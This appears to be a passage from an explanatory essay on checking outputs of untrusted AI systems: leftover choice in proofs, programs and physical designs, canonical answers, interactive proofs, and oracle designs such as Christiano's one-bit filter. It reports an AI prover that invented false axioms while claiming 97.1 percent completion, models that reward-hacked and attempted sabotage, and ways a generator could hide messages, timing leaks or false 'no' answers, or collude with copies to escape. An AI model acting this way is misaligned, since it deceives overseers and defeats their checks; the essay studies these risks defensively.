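Training improved accuracy, but the first score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both scores ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. The reasoning apparently wasn't helping, so training for correct answers didn't keep it informative.

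Yu and colleagues avoided the decline by also rewarding the two qualities. Both improved, and accuracy was as high as with ordinary training. Training beforehand on a small set of good worked examples also helped. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* similarly suggests that earlier attempts to make solutions checkable may have lost some accuracy because they gave the model no room to reason before it wrote the solutions.

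In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito compared 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They gave weaker models the first part of each piece and recorded whether those models could then reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can do well on both. The comparison doesn't show that training made any particular model's reasoning worse.

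### Why good motives aren't enough

Drift doesn't depend on the generator's motives. If the hospital replaced its AI with a trusted one and still asked for the earliest finish, it would get the same fragile schedule. A well-meaning generator could warn the hospital about the short gaps, but only if it noticed them and knew they mattered.

The obvious remedy is to measure the quality that got worse. This works for that quality, but it can increase the pressure on others. Suppose the hospital now accepts only schedules with average gaps between operations. Early finishes also conflict with staff breaks, again with a correlation of −0.5, and gaps and breaks are unrelated. Once the gaps are fixed, the correlation between early finishes and breaks becomes

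−0.5 / √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ −0.58.

The earliest of 100 such schedules will have breaks about 1.45 standard deviations below average, compared with 1.25 before the new rule. The schedule can no longer save time on the gaps, so it saves more on the breaks.

An added measure can also be a poor stand-in for the quality people care about. Kadam tested a method that has a model repeatedly revise its code in response to a static analyzer. The analyzer found fewer faults, but an AI judge rated the code lower for every model. The method reduced the share of correct programs by up to 10 percentage points on one older benchmark, but made no clear difference on newer programming contests. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so most couldn't have detected such a side effect.

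Training against a weak check may also change a model's motives. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempted sabotage. A generator that learns a shortcut without meaning to cheat could therefore come to intend harm.

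## Is the leftover choice more dangerous in proofs, programs or physical designs?

A generator can do little with its choice of answer if the user throws the answer away after the check. Users can do that with many proofs, but a program is useful only if someone runs it, and a bridge only if someone builds it. Five questions help to compare the three:

| Question | Proof | Program | Physical design |
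|---|---|---|---|
| Can users discard it after the check? | Yes, if they need only the theorem | No, they need to run it | No, they need to build it |
| Are valid answers interchangeable in use? | Yes, in later formal work | Only in the checked properties | Rarely |
| Does it act on the world? | Only through its readers | Yes, through whatever it can access | Yes, directly |
| Does the verifier's model cover its effects? | Yes, as far as the theorem's truth goes | Often outputs, seldom timing or energy use | Only approximately |
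| Can people undo the harm? | Not once someone has read it | Often, but not leaked secrets | Often not |

Proofs are usually the safest output to accept from an untrusted AI, and physical designs are usually the most dangerous, but this depends on how people use the output.

### Proofs that users can delete

Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. If an AI proves that a number is prime, later proofs can use that fact in the same way whichever proof the AI chose. Lean's *Propositions* adds that compiled programs leave proofs out, so the choice can't affect how a program runs either. According to the official Lean textbook, a proof carries no information except that its statement is true.

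Mathematicians can therefore keep the theorem and delete the proof. But then nobody can recheck the proof if someone later finds a bug in the kernel, as happened after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A safer compromise is to store the proof where only checking programs can read it, because proof irrelevance doesn't protect people or AI systems from a message embedded in a proof they read.

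A proof may also contain something that users want to keep. The usual way to prove that a hospital schedule without clashes exists is to present one, and the generator chooses which. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Kyle Miller gives a simpler example, the statement that there is a natural number equal to itself. One proof presents 0 and another presents 1. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so if users could extract the number from a proof, they could show that 0 equals 1. Lean therefore forbids such extraction, except where a proof contains no such choice.

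Users who want the number itself can ask for a value paired with a proof about it, as a later discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) recommends. Lean then treats 0 and 1 as different answers, so the generator's choice matters again. Lean also has an axiom that produces an object from any proof that one exists, and the object is the same whichever proof the generator supplied. But according to Lean's textbook, nobody can compute such an object, so the hospital would still have no schedule.

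The same distinction applies to solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two yes-or-no settings, x and y, and four conditions:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

The first two conditions together require x, and the last two then contradict each other, so no setting satisfies them all. Another proof could start from the last two conditions, which together rule out x. If the conditions describe an attack on a computer network, both proofs show that the attack is impossible, and the security team can discard either proof. If an attack is possible, the solver returns an example of one, and its choice of example could influence which weakness the team fixes first.

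### Programs with the same outputs

Lean also treats two functions as equal if they give the same result for every input. Lean's textbook gives the example of a function that returns x and one that returns 0 + x. A theorem about such functions therefore can't show that one is faster than the other. To prove anything about speed, somebody has to add a model of how the machine runs the program.

Timing is especially important in cryptography. Alice, for example, needs a program that computes aP from her secret number a. A common method reads the binary digits of a from left to right, doubling a running total at each digit and adding P if the digit is 1. A program that skips the addition when the digit is 0 takes longer for secrets with more 1s. Someone who can follow the individual steps, perhaps by measuring the computer's power consumption, may be able to recover the whole secret.

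A safer program performs the addition every time and ignores the result when the digit is 0. Both programs return the same point, so a check of their outputs accepts both. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that timing differences of this kind can reveal secret keys. A generator could deliberately weaken Alice's encryption by returning the first program and justifying it as simpler and faster.

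Even very thorough proofs can leave timing out. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification says. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, that about 1,200 lines of startup code have run correctly, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof shows that the kernel doesn't leak secrets through the data it stores, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing. The original version of that proof, in *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, covered 8,830 lines of C and also left out timing leaks.

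*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) illustrates how such a leak works. Two programs share a cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. When one program reads from main memory, it changes what the cache holds. This slows one of the other program's reads, and the delay reveals which part of memory the first program used.

A leak like this can be accidental, but an untrusted program could also cause it on purpose while still producing correct outputs, by reading one part of memory to signal 0 and another to signal 1. *Time Protection* (2018) warns that deliberate leaks are a real risk even where nobody knows how to exploit an accidental one. It argues that operating systems should prevent timing leaks just as they protect memory.

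Researchers are now trying to add this protection to seL4's proofs. They can't simply reuse the proof that the C code behaves like an earlier Haskell version, because programs with the same behavior may read different parts of memory. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on extending that proof to show that the C code stays within its permitted part of memory. But a better proof may not be enough. According to Sison (2026), Qian Ge tested one x86 and two Arm platforms and found some timing leaks impossible to close, because the processors had no way to clear or turn off the parts responsible.

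### Letting the AI write only the proof

People can avoid much of this danger by giving the AI a finished program and asking only for a proof that it is correct. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) did this with their CryptoProver system. They tested it on Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses.

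The researchers supplied the program, formal statements of what its public functions must do, and a library of facts to take as given. The AI could write only the proofs and the intermediate claims those proofs needed. A useless intermediate claim couldn't weaken the final result, because a program verifier called Verus still had to verify every statement about the public functions.

Claude Fable 5 finished the work in 11.4 hours for about $467. Its proof used the same 48 axioms the researchers had supplied, but was otherwise very different from an existing human one. It had 196 proof functions and the human proof had 235, with only 88 in both. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished in 62 hours. Users of the library run the same code whichever proof the developers keep.

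Sun and colleagues point out that their result doesn't cover timing or other side channels. If the AI had written the program, it could have added a leak through one of these channels. But the AI couldn't change the code, so any such leak must have been there already.

This protection works only if the AI can't change anything else. An early version of CryptoProver relied partly on written instructions to restrict the AI, which reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of what the library needed. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the AI had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false. One of them implied that any string of bytes was the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five other proofs caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. Software enforced only the rule against changing the statements to be proved, and that rule held through all 451 rounds of work.

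The later version therefore uses eight automatic checks, including ones that reject new axioms and attempts to copy the original proof from the project's history. But the checks stop only the kinds of cheating that the researchers thought of. Philipp planted defects to test a similar system. Its verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that protected the rest of the process failed in six places, which Philipp then fixed. AI agents also wrote the code for that system's checkers, so they had choices about a running program as well as about proofs.

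CryptoProver's approach needs an existing program. If a hospital has the AI write a new scheduling program, the AI again chooses its timing and everything else the specification omits. The approach also doesn't help people who read the proof. Sun and colleagues say it is still unclear whether developers will be able to maintain the AI's proofs as the library changes.

### Structures that are strong only when perfect

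In his 1972 paper *Optimization as a generator of structural instability*, the engineer J. M. T. Thompson warned that making a structure as strong as possible in theory can make it sensitive to small flaws in practice.

For example, a metal panel with ribs can buckle in two ways. The whole panel can bend, or the sheet can wrinkle between the ribs. Suppose a design can carry 120 tons before it bends but only 80 before it wrinkles, so it fails at 80. Moving some metal from the ribs to the sheet might raise the wrinkling load and lower the bending load until both are 100 tons. The panel's calculated strength would then be 25 percent higher.

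But the panel is now close to failing in both ways at once. A slight bend makes the sheet wrinkle sooner, and the wrinkled sheet resists bending less. A panel with a small flaw may therefore collapse well below 100 tons. Triantafyllidis and Peek (1992), in *On Stability and the Worst Imperfection Shape in Solids*, explain that raising a structure's lowest buckling load tends to make it coincide with the next one. When a designer can adjust more features, more ways of buckling occur at the same load.

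Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, study an even simpler case, a column with a slight tilt θ. For small tilts, the greatest load it can carry is about

ideal load × (1 − Sθ^(2/3)),

where S measures how sensitive the column is to flaws. The power ⅔ means that even very small flaws matter. If a certain tilt costs 20 percent of the column's strength, a tilt one-eighth as large still costs 5 percent. When the researchers minimized sensitivity as well as cost, the best design was a stockier column made of weaker material.

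A verifier that assumes perfect construction would accept the fragile panel. An AI could return it through drift, by searching for the strongest design on paper, or through harmful selection, by choosing the panel in order to make it fail. Testing one panel would reveal little about the others because, unlike identical copies of a program, each panel has its own flaws.

Rejecting the panels with the biggest flaws may not remove the most dangerous ones. Yang and Schneider (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, simulated thin cylinders with a single dent as deep as the wall was thick. They compressed each cylinder half as far as a perfect one should withstand in classical theory. It buckled only if the dent's size was between 0.82 and 0.99 times half the wavelength of a typical buckle. Someone who knew this could choose a dent that did more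 damage than a larger one.

A better remedy is to include flaws in the check. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, simulated a dome with many random flaws and chose the thickness of its struts in two ways, using the same amount of material. One design had the highest average strength, and the other was designed for consistency as well. The second design's strength varied 51 percent less but was 35 percent lower on average. Triantafyllidis and Peek derive conditions for finding the most damaging small flaw, which a verifier could use as a test.

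Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, warn that optimization can make a structure more sensitive to flaws, but they also describe an optimized dome that was less sensitive than one that hadn't been optimized. Engineers therefore need to test each design's sensitivity instead of assuming that a stronger design is more sensitive.

Even a check that accounts for flaws may omit other physical effects, such as those Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit apparently relied on. A factory can also depart from the approved design, for example by inserting a hardware trojan.

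The same concerns are stronger for biological designs. A computer model may check one property of a proposed molecule or organism, but it covers few of the possible effects on a living body or an ecosystem. If an organism can reproduce, people may be unable to remove it after it is released.

### When the ranking is wrong

Some theorems are dangerous even if nobody reads the proof. Suppose a bank asks an AI to find out whether an attacker could break its encryption within an hour. A proof that this is possible might contain the attack, so deleting the proof helps. But if the theorem becomes public, criminals will know that an attack is worth looking for. That danger comes from the bank's question and doesn't depend on which proof the AI chose, since every valid proof establishes the same fact.

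Some programs are nearly as safe as proofs. Someone who wants to factor a large number can run an AI's program on an isolated computer, copy out the two factors by hand, multiply them to check, and then erase everything. The program's speed and memory use don't matter if nobody else can observe them.

A physical design can also be harmless. The buyer of a shelf bracket can hang ten times the expected weight from it before use, and replace it cheaply if it bends later. A program that controls an insulin pump is far more dangerous, because one wrong dose can kill the patient before anyone notices the fault.

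## Can a question be posed so that only one answer passes?

A company that needs a program has to keep it after the check, whereas a mathematician can delete a proof. But the company may be able to ask a question that leaves the generator nothing to choose. Factoring RSA-260 was such a question, because only one pair of primes passes. For most questions, the asker has to add a rule that singles out one valid answer, which computer scientists call the *canonical answer*. The rule could be to give the shortest valid answer, or the alphabetically first of the shortest if there are several.

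Stating such a rule takes one sentence. Making an untrusted generator follow it is much harder.

### A proof, one bit at a time

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* imagines a genie that is far more intelligent than people, wants to destroy civilization, and can communicate only through a filter. Christiano rejects a proof checker as the filter, because a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could pass and still contain a threat that frightens readers into giving the genie more power.

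He therefore has the filter keep the proof and report only "yes" or "no", depending on whether it received a valid one. A single bit is too short for a threat, but a series of them is enough to recover a whole proof. Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the shortest valid ones are 0110, 0111 and 1011. The asker doesn't know this and asks:

| Is there a valid proof that... | Report | What the asker can conclude |
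|---|---|---|
| is 1 bit long? | No | |
| is 2 bits long? | No | |
| is 3 bits long? | No | |
| is 4 bits long? | Yes | The shortest proof has 4 bits |
| has 4 bits and begins with 0? | Yes | It starts 0 |
| has 4 bits and begins with 00? | No | It starts 01 |
| has 4 bits and begins with 010? | No | It starts 011 |
| is 0110? | Yes | It is 0110 |

The asker ends up with the alphabetically first of the shortest valid proofs. A genie that wanted to return 1011 could not do so if it answered every question honestly. A real AI system wouldn't know every proof, so the procedure would return the first, in the same order, of the proofs the system could find.

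### Adding random constraints

This takes about two questions per bit, or two trillion questions for a proof of a trillion bits. Christiano also describes a version that needs only about 80. The asker first finds the proof's length by binary search, starting with whether there is a proof of at most half a trillion bits, which takes about 40 questions. The asker then adds random constraints until only one valid proof is left, and the filter releases that proof whole.

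To make a constraint, the asker tosses a coin for each position in the proof and counts the 1s at the positions that came up heads. One more toss decides whether the count must be even or odd. Any particular proof satisfies this with probability ½, so if there are N solutions, k constraints leave

N/2ᵏ

of them on average. With 1,024 solutions, ten constraints leave an average of one. A second binary search, for the right k, takes about another 40 questions.

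Ten constraints leave one solution on average, but they can leave none or several, so it helps to add an eleventh. Any given solution then survives with probability 1/2,048. If it does, each of the other 1,023 also survives with probability 1/2,048, so the chance that any of them does is below one half. Each solution is therefore the only survivor with probability at least 1/4,096. These probabilities add up over the 1,024 solutions, so exactly one solution survives at least a quarter of the time. If none or several survive, the asker can draw new constraints.

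No solution is more than about twice as likely as another to be the one that remains. If a fraction ε of the solutions is harmful, the risk that a harmful one remains is at most about 2ε, even if the generator favors harmful solutions. *Syndrome decoding of Reed-Muller codes and tensor decomposition over finite fields* (2017) proves a similar result, that each of t solutions is the only one to remain with probability at least 1/(7t).

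Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani introduced this method in the 1980s to study whether hard problems are hard because they have many solutions. They proved that if an efficient algorithm could solve every problem with at most one solution, an efficient randomized algorithm could solve every problem in NP, so having only one solution doesn't make a problem easy.

The number of solutions, N, is unknown in this setting, so the right number of constraints to add, k, is unknown too. If answers have n bits, k has about n plausible values, and picking one at random isolates a single solution with probability about 1/n. *Quantum algorithm for Valiant-Vazirani reduction* (2026) describes trying every value of k from 0 to n + 3 in turn.

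A success probability of 1/n is hard to improve on. *Algorithmic Aspects of Todas Theorem* (2025) points out that no method that chooses its constraints without seeing the problem can do substantially better. Examining the problem first probably doesn't help much either. According to *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation* (Ben Daniel, 2026), if a method using constraints of this kind succeeded with a probability of about 1/√n, every problem in NP would have reasonably small circuits, which most computer scientists doubt. *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about a wider class of methods that succeed with any constant probability.

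Christiano's asker avoids this limit by getting help from the genie. *BQP, meet NP* (2024) notes that isolation works with constant probability once the approximate number of solutions is known. The genie's yes-or-no answers provide that estimate, but only if the genie is honest.

### A "no" comes without evidence

The filter reports "yes" only after it has received a valid proof, so the genie can't fake a "yes", but it can fake a "no" by withholding a proof it has found.

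In the four-bit example, the genie can change the result to 1011 with one false "no", by claiming that no proof begins with 0 and answering every other question honestly. More generally, if the genie always pretends that only one particular proof exists, asking for one bit at a time gives no protection, because the asker will extract that proof and any message it contains.

The faster version has the same weakness. Suppose there are 1,024 solutions, but the genie answers "no" whenever there are five or more constraints. The asker concludes that four constraints leave only one solution, when they leave about 64. The genie can return any of those 64 as its final answer, which gives it about six bits of choice.

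Christiano's defense was to punish every "no". Each question goes to a new genie, which cares about its own release above all else. The asker releases it after a "yes" and destroys it after a "no", so a genie that can find a proof has every reason to provide it. But the asker also destroys genies that answered honestly because they had no proof to give. In the example, that would happen to five of the eight.

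For a more realistic version, Christiano suggested an AI whose only goal is to have a reward button pressed before a punishment button. He thought building such an AI would be much easier than building one that shares human values.

### Would separate copies cooperate?

Commenters objected that the genies might work together without communicating. Each could reason that the others are in the same position and will probably reach the same decision. If they all admitted only to proofs containing a certain message, the message would get out and might persuade somebody to free an AI that served all their goals.

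Christiano replied that his scheme would work even if the genies could talk freely with each other. A genie that gives a false "no" is certain to be destroyed, and nothing the other genies do later can make up for that. If each genie puts its own release first, they all prefer to answer honestly.

This reply depends on the genies having exactly those preferences. One commenter imagined genies that want paperclips, staples and buckets. If a freed AI would make some of each, every genie might gain more from the conspiracy than it would lose through punishment. Christiano agreed that the scheme would then fail, but thought one could choose goals that a later escape couldn't help achieve, such as making the first paperclip as soon as possible.

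Christiano later added a note to the essay that the scheme doesn't work at all, and wrote in the comments that the problem as he had stated it was too vague. A commenter had suggested that the genies might commit to cooperating before they knew which of them would have to make the sacrifice. Christiano also had no way to prove what a rational AI would do. For example, an AI that wants its reward button pressed might not press it if it suspected that it was in a simulation and that whether the real button got pressed depended on its restraint.

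The filter still works as he described, since no genie can get an invalid proof past it. The scheme fails because a "no" depends on the genie's motives, which the asker was trying not to rely on.

### How to prove a "no"

One remedy is to demand evidence for a "no" as well. This is difficult because a short, easily checked certificate for every "no" would imply that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples shows how large such evidence can get in practice.

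An interactive proof avoids long certificates by letting the verifier ask random questions. Suppose a generator claims that two networks have different shapes, so that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one, relabels its points at random, shows the generator the result, and asks which network it came from. If the shapes differ, a powerful enough generator can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 40 times in a row is about one in a trillion.

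In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes (a theorem known as IP = PSPACE). These problems include showing that no valid proof begins with 00.

The method turns a logical claim into a claim about polynomials. One example is the four conditions on x and y that the security team's solver found contradictory: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the expressions for all four conditions gives a polynomial P(x, y), and "no solution" means that its values for the four true-or-false settings add up to 0.

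1. The generator adds P(x, 0) and P(x, 1) and sends the result, 2x − 2x². The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 3, and calculates 2 × 3 − 2 × 9 = −12. The generator sends the polynomial P(3, y). The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are both −6, add up to −12.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 2, and calculates P(3, 2) from the original conditions. The result is 100, and the polynomial from step 2 must give the same value.

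Without the fourth condition, x = y = 1 is a solution. The true polynomial in step 1 becomes 2x − x², whose values at 0 and 1 add to 1. A generator that claims there is no solution must send a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. Unless the verifier happens to pick one of those points, the generator must send another false polynomial in step 2, which the verifier's own calculation will almost certainly expose in step 3.

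With two variables, trying all four settings would be easier. With 100 variables there are 2^100 settings, but the verifier needs only about 100 short rounds.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) applies this to canonical answers. It defines a proof system in which, with high probability, the verifier outputs either the canonical answer or nothing, even if the prover is malicious. Methods like the one above can establish that an answer is the alphabetically first, but they take many rounds. For some problems, a few rounds are enough. For example, there may be many ways to match the points of two networks with the same shape, and a few rounds can single out the first. But doing the same for the hardest problems in NP would overturn a widely held belief about complexity.

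### What the proof costs

The verifier's work is easy, but the generator may have to add up the polynomial's values over every possible setting. In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) estimate that a general-purpose prover could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes, even at ten million settings per second. They built a prover based on a method from the 1960s that can handle more than 50. Its verifier never took more than 0.2 milliseconds on the test problems. But an ordinary modern solver, which doesn't produce interactive proofs, was about 100,000 times faster than their prover.

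Suitable problems can require much less computation. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues built a prover that stores formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compact charts of when a formula is true. Answering the verifier's questions took about 2.8 times as long as solving the problem. On the largest of a set of problems about a domino game, the prover needed 25 seconds and the verifier about one second. A competing program that wrote conventional proofs needed 81 minutes, and checking those proofs took at least another 86 minutes, though the program was written in a slower programming language.

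The tradeoff is that the verifier may accept a false answer. In the main tests, the chance of this was at most about one in 800 million, and repeating the exchange reduces it further.

Couillard and colleagues' method proves how many solutions a problem has, so it could prove that a question has exactly one valid answer. If it did, the asker wouldn't need a rule to choose among valid answers.

None of this comes close to finding the first proof of a theorem. A proof of 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, and each bit is a variable in the claim that no earlier proof exists. Czerner and colleagues note that no protocol can keep the prover's work manageable for every problem of this kind unless a widely held assumption about NP is false. More capable AI systems will presumably find faster methods for particular problems, but a generator may still find a proof easily and be unable to show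 that no earlier one exists.

### Silence and timing

Even an AI that can prove every "no" can refuse to answer. For each question, the asker then gets either the correct answer or nothing. For example, a company might ask about three battery designs, and an AI that wanted the company to build the second could answer truthfully about that one and stay silent about the other two.

The asker can limit how much information the AI sends by refusing to answer. Suppose there are 80 questions, each with only one answer that passes, and the AI can prove that answer every time. If the asker continues after a refusal, the AI can choose whether to answer each question, so it can send up to 80 bits. If the asker stops for good at the first refusal, the AI can choose only where to stop. That leaves 81 possibilities, or about 6.3 bits. But if an honest AI gets stuck on the third question, it can't help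 with the rest.

This works only if the asker writes all the questions in advance. If the asker thinks of a new question after a refusal, the AI can influence what people work on next. The asker could also mix in questions of known difficulty and stop using a system that fails too many easy ones. However, the questions people most want answered are often those whose difficulty nobody can estimate.

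Timing is easier to deal with. If an answer can arrive at any second within ten minutes, the choice of second can carry about nine bits. Christiano's fixed release time removes that choice. With an interactive proof, the verifier should also be inside the sealed system, so that only its final verdict leaves and nobody outside can observe the timing of individual messages.

### Is one safe bit any use?

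An *oracle* is an AI system restricted to answering questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has described an especially restricted one in an imaginary conversation between Alice and Bob. People choose a theorem, and the AI tries to prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier outputs 1 if it receives a valid proof and 0 if it doesn't, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Bob, who has found a flaw in each of Alice's earlier designs, agrees that this one might be safe but calls it useless.

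Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Bob asks how that would protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. He says such an oracle could have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but it would have put MIRI's research only a week or a month ahead, because the hard part of that research is working out which theorems to prove. If the oracle could suggest the theorems, it would regain a large channel for influencing people.

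Many useful questions have answers that people can check. Aaronson, in *The NP genie*, imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person. One could ask it where to dig for lost historical records, or what experiment would reveal new physics. Aaronson adds that, because of binary search, having this genie is roughly equivalent to getting "hotter" or "colder" hints. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because proofs are easy to check and no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.

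Yes-or-no answers can also add up to more than Bob allows. If engineers can write a complete specification for a chip, they can extract a whole design by asking about it one bit at a time, though they would still need the "no" answers to be honest or certified.

But people can be poor verifiers. One of Aaronson's commenters pointed out that a plan to stop climate change may not work even if people expect it to, and thought an adversarial oracle would more likely lead to dystopia than utopia. Aaronson also counts the genie's silence as valuable information that no evidence exists, but we can infer that only if the genie is honest.

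Bob's objection is therefore strongest where nobody can write the specification. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude's help in November 2026, shows another limit. People now have a checked proof, which is far more than one bit, but many mathematicians still want to know why the theorem is true. A bare "yes" would have been safer but would have told them even less.

### Questions designed to have one answer

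Canonical answers already work for some practical problems. Suppose a hospital wants to use as much as possible of ten hours of operating time, divided between two surgeons. The first can work at most six hours and the second at most seven. Any division that adds up to ten hours, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 5, is optimal. If the hospital also requires that the first surgeon get as many of those hours as possible, the only valid answer is 6 and 4. The hospital can confirm this without searching, because the total can't exceed ten and the first surgeon can't work more than six.

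*Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) shows how to make only one answer pass for any linear program, a problem that maximizes a weighted total subject to limits on other weighted totals. Along with its answer, the generator supplies a second set of numbers proving that no higher total is possible. For a problem with d variables and limits, checking takes time proportional to about d², while the fastest general method the paper cites for finding a solution takes about d^2.37.

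Another example is 3SUM, the search for three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A verifier can confirm in about n^1.5 steps that a triple is the alphabetically first, which is much faster than the new method for finding one, at n^1.9992. This works because there is a fairly quick way to prove that part of the list contains no triple that adds up to zero. In general, canonical answers are practical when both a "yes" and a "no" are easy to prove.

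Goemans and colleagues suggest using canonical answers for shared cryptographic parameters, so that a central authority could show that it "had no choice". That would stop the dishonest official Jerry from searching for a weak curve after the public had agreed on a rule, but not from proposing a rule that he already knew would lead to one.

Digital signatures show that prescribing a single answer doesn't guarantee that only that answer will pass. In the ElGamal scheme, a signer can hide information in its choice of the random number t. Many newer systems, including Ed25519, calculate the corresponding number from the message and the secret key, so an honest signer always produces the same signature for the same message. But a verifier doesn't know the secret key, so it can't check whether the signer followed this rule. A dishonest signer can pick the number freely, and the signature will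 still pass.

Other schemes allow only one valid signature. In one form of RSA, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and a signature s is valid if sᵉ and the message's hash leave the same remainder when divided by n. With n = 33, e = 3 and a hash of 5, the only valid signature from 0 to 32 is 14, because 14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but a properly made key still allows only one valid signature for each hash. The signer can't hide anything in the signature, but it could have hidden something in the key, and it can still refuse to sign.

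### When one answer is too much to ask

David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed a series of measures, with weaker ones for problems that don't allow the strongest. The strongest requires a proof that the answer is the only valid one, which leaves no room for a hidden message.

Sometimes the valid answers differ only in ways that don't matter. If a hospital has ten identical operating rooms, there are about 3.6 million ways to number them, and the choice of numbering could carry nearly 22 bits of information. The hospital can remove this choice by putting every schedule into a *normal form*, for example by renumbering the rooms alphabetically by the name of each room's first patient. The software that does this has to be trustworthy, but it can be very simple.

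A normal form removes only harmless differences. If it doesn't matter which color is which in the chain of 101 countries, the asker can rename the first country's color red and the second's green. This divides the number of valid colorings by six but leaves 99 of the original 101.6 bits.

If a normal form is hard to compute, the asker can keep the solution in a sealed system and let users ask only certain questions about it. Somebody must prove that each permitted question has the same answer for all equivalent solutions. For example, hospital staff could ask when a patient's operation starts, but not which of the identical rooms the AI numbered 7.

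Most valid answers to practical questions differ in ways that matter. For these, Dalrymple suggests counting the answers that lead to different behavior and limiting the information that the choice among them can carry, perhaps to two bits a day. For the rest, he suggests entropy regularization, which pushes a system to spread its choices across the valid answers.

Two bits a day would be a severe limit, since one coloring of the 101 countries would use more than seven weeks' allowance. The limit would also protect less over time, because a generator could accumulate 60 bits in a month. By the bound for harmful selection, each day's two bits can multiply the risk by up to four, so ten days could multiply it by about a million. A daily limit therefore works best when the answers serve separate purposes and no reader combines them.

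All these measures restrict what a generator can do. A different proposal, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to leave the generator with no reason to influence its readers.

### The only valid answer may be a bad one

A canonical answer can be harmful even though nobody selected it. Christiano gives the example of asking for a cure for cancer when almost every treatment that meets the specification would also wipe out humanity, so taking away the generator's choice wouldn't help.

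The rule itself can also pick out a rare bad answer. Suppose the railway asks for the alphabetically first plan for closing its 101 stations on three nights labeled blue, green and red. The stations then alternate between blue and green, starting with blue. This plan closes 51 stations on the blue night, the same crippling choice a saboteur would have made.

Asking for the shortest program has a similar danger, since leaving out a security check makes a program shorter. Such a rule produces drift even with a perfectly honest generator. An asker with a choice of rules should therefore avoid those that reward extreme answers. The asker should also check the canonical answer for obvious problems before using it. But if the asker keeps rejecting answers and moving to the next one on the list until one looks acceptable, the process again involves a choice, made by whoever decides what looks acceptable.

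## Can an oracle be given no reason to influence its readers?

A rule that allows only one answer restricts what a generator can say without changing its goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to design an oracle that has nothing to gain from influencing people, or little ability to do so. They assume that the oracle may be far more intelligent than any person, that it would earn the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would get people to release it.

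One proposed design, the *counterfactual oracle*, gets no reward for any answer that people read. Another, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a short list of answers.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The counterfactual oracle is meant mainly for forecasts, which are hard to check because the forecast can change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on this effect, which computer scientists call performative prediction.

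Suppose a newspaper asks an AI how likely a bank is to fail this month. The bank has a 10 percent chance of failing if its depositors stay calm, and a 95 percent chance if they panic and withdraw their money. They panic if the newspaper prints a forecast above 50 percent.

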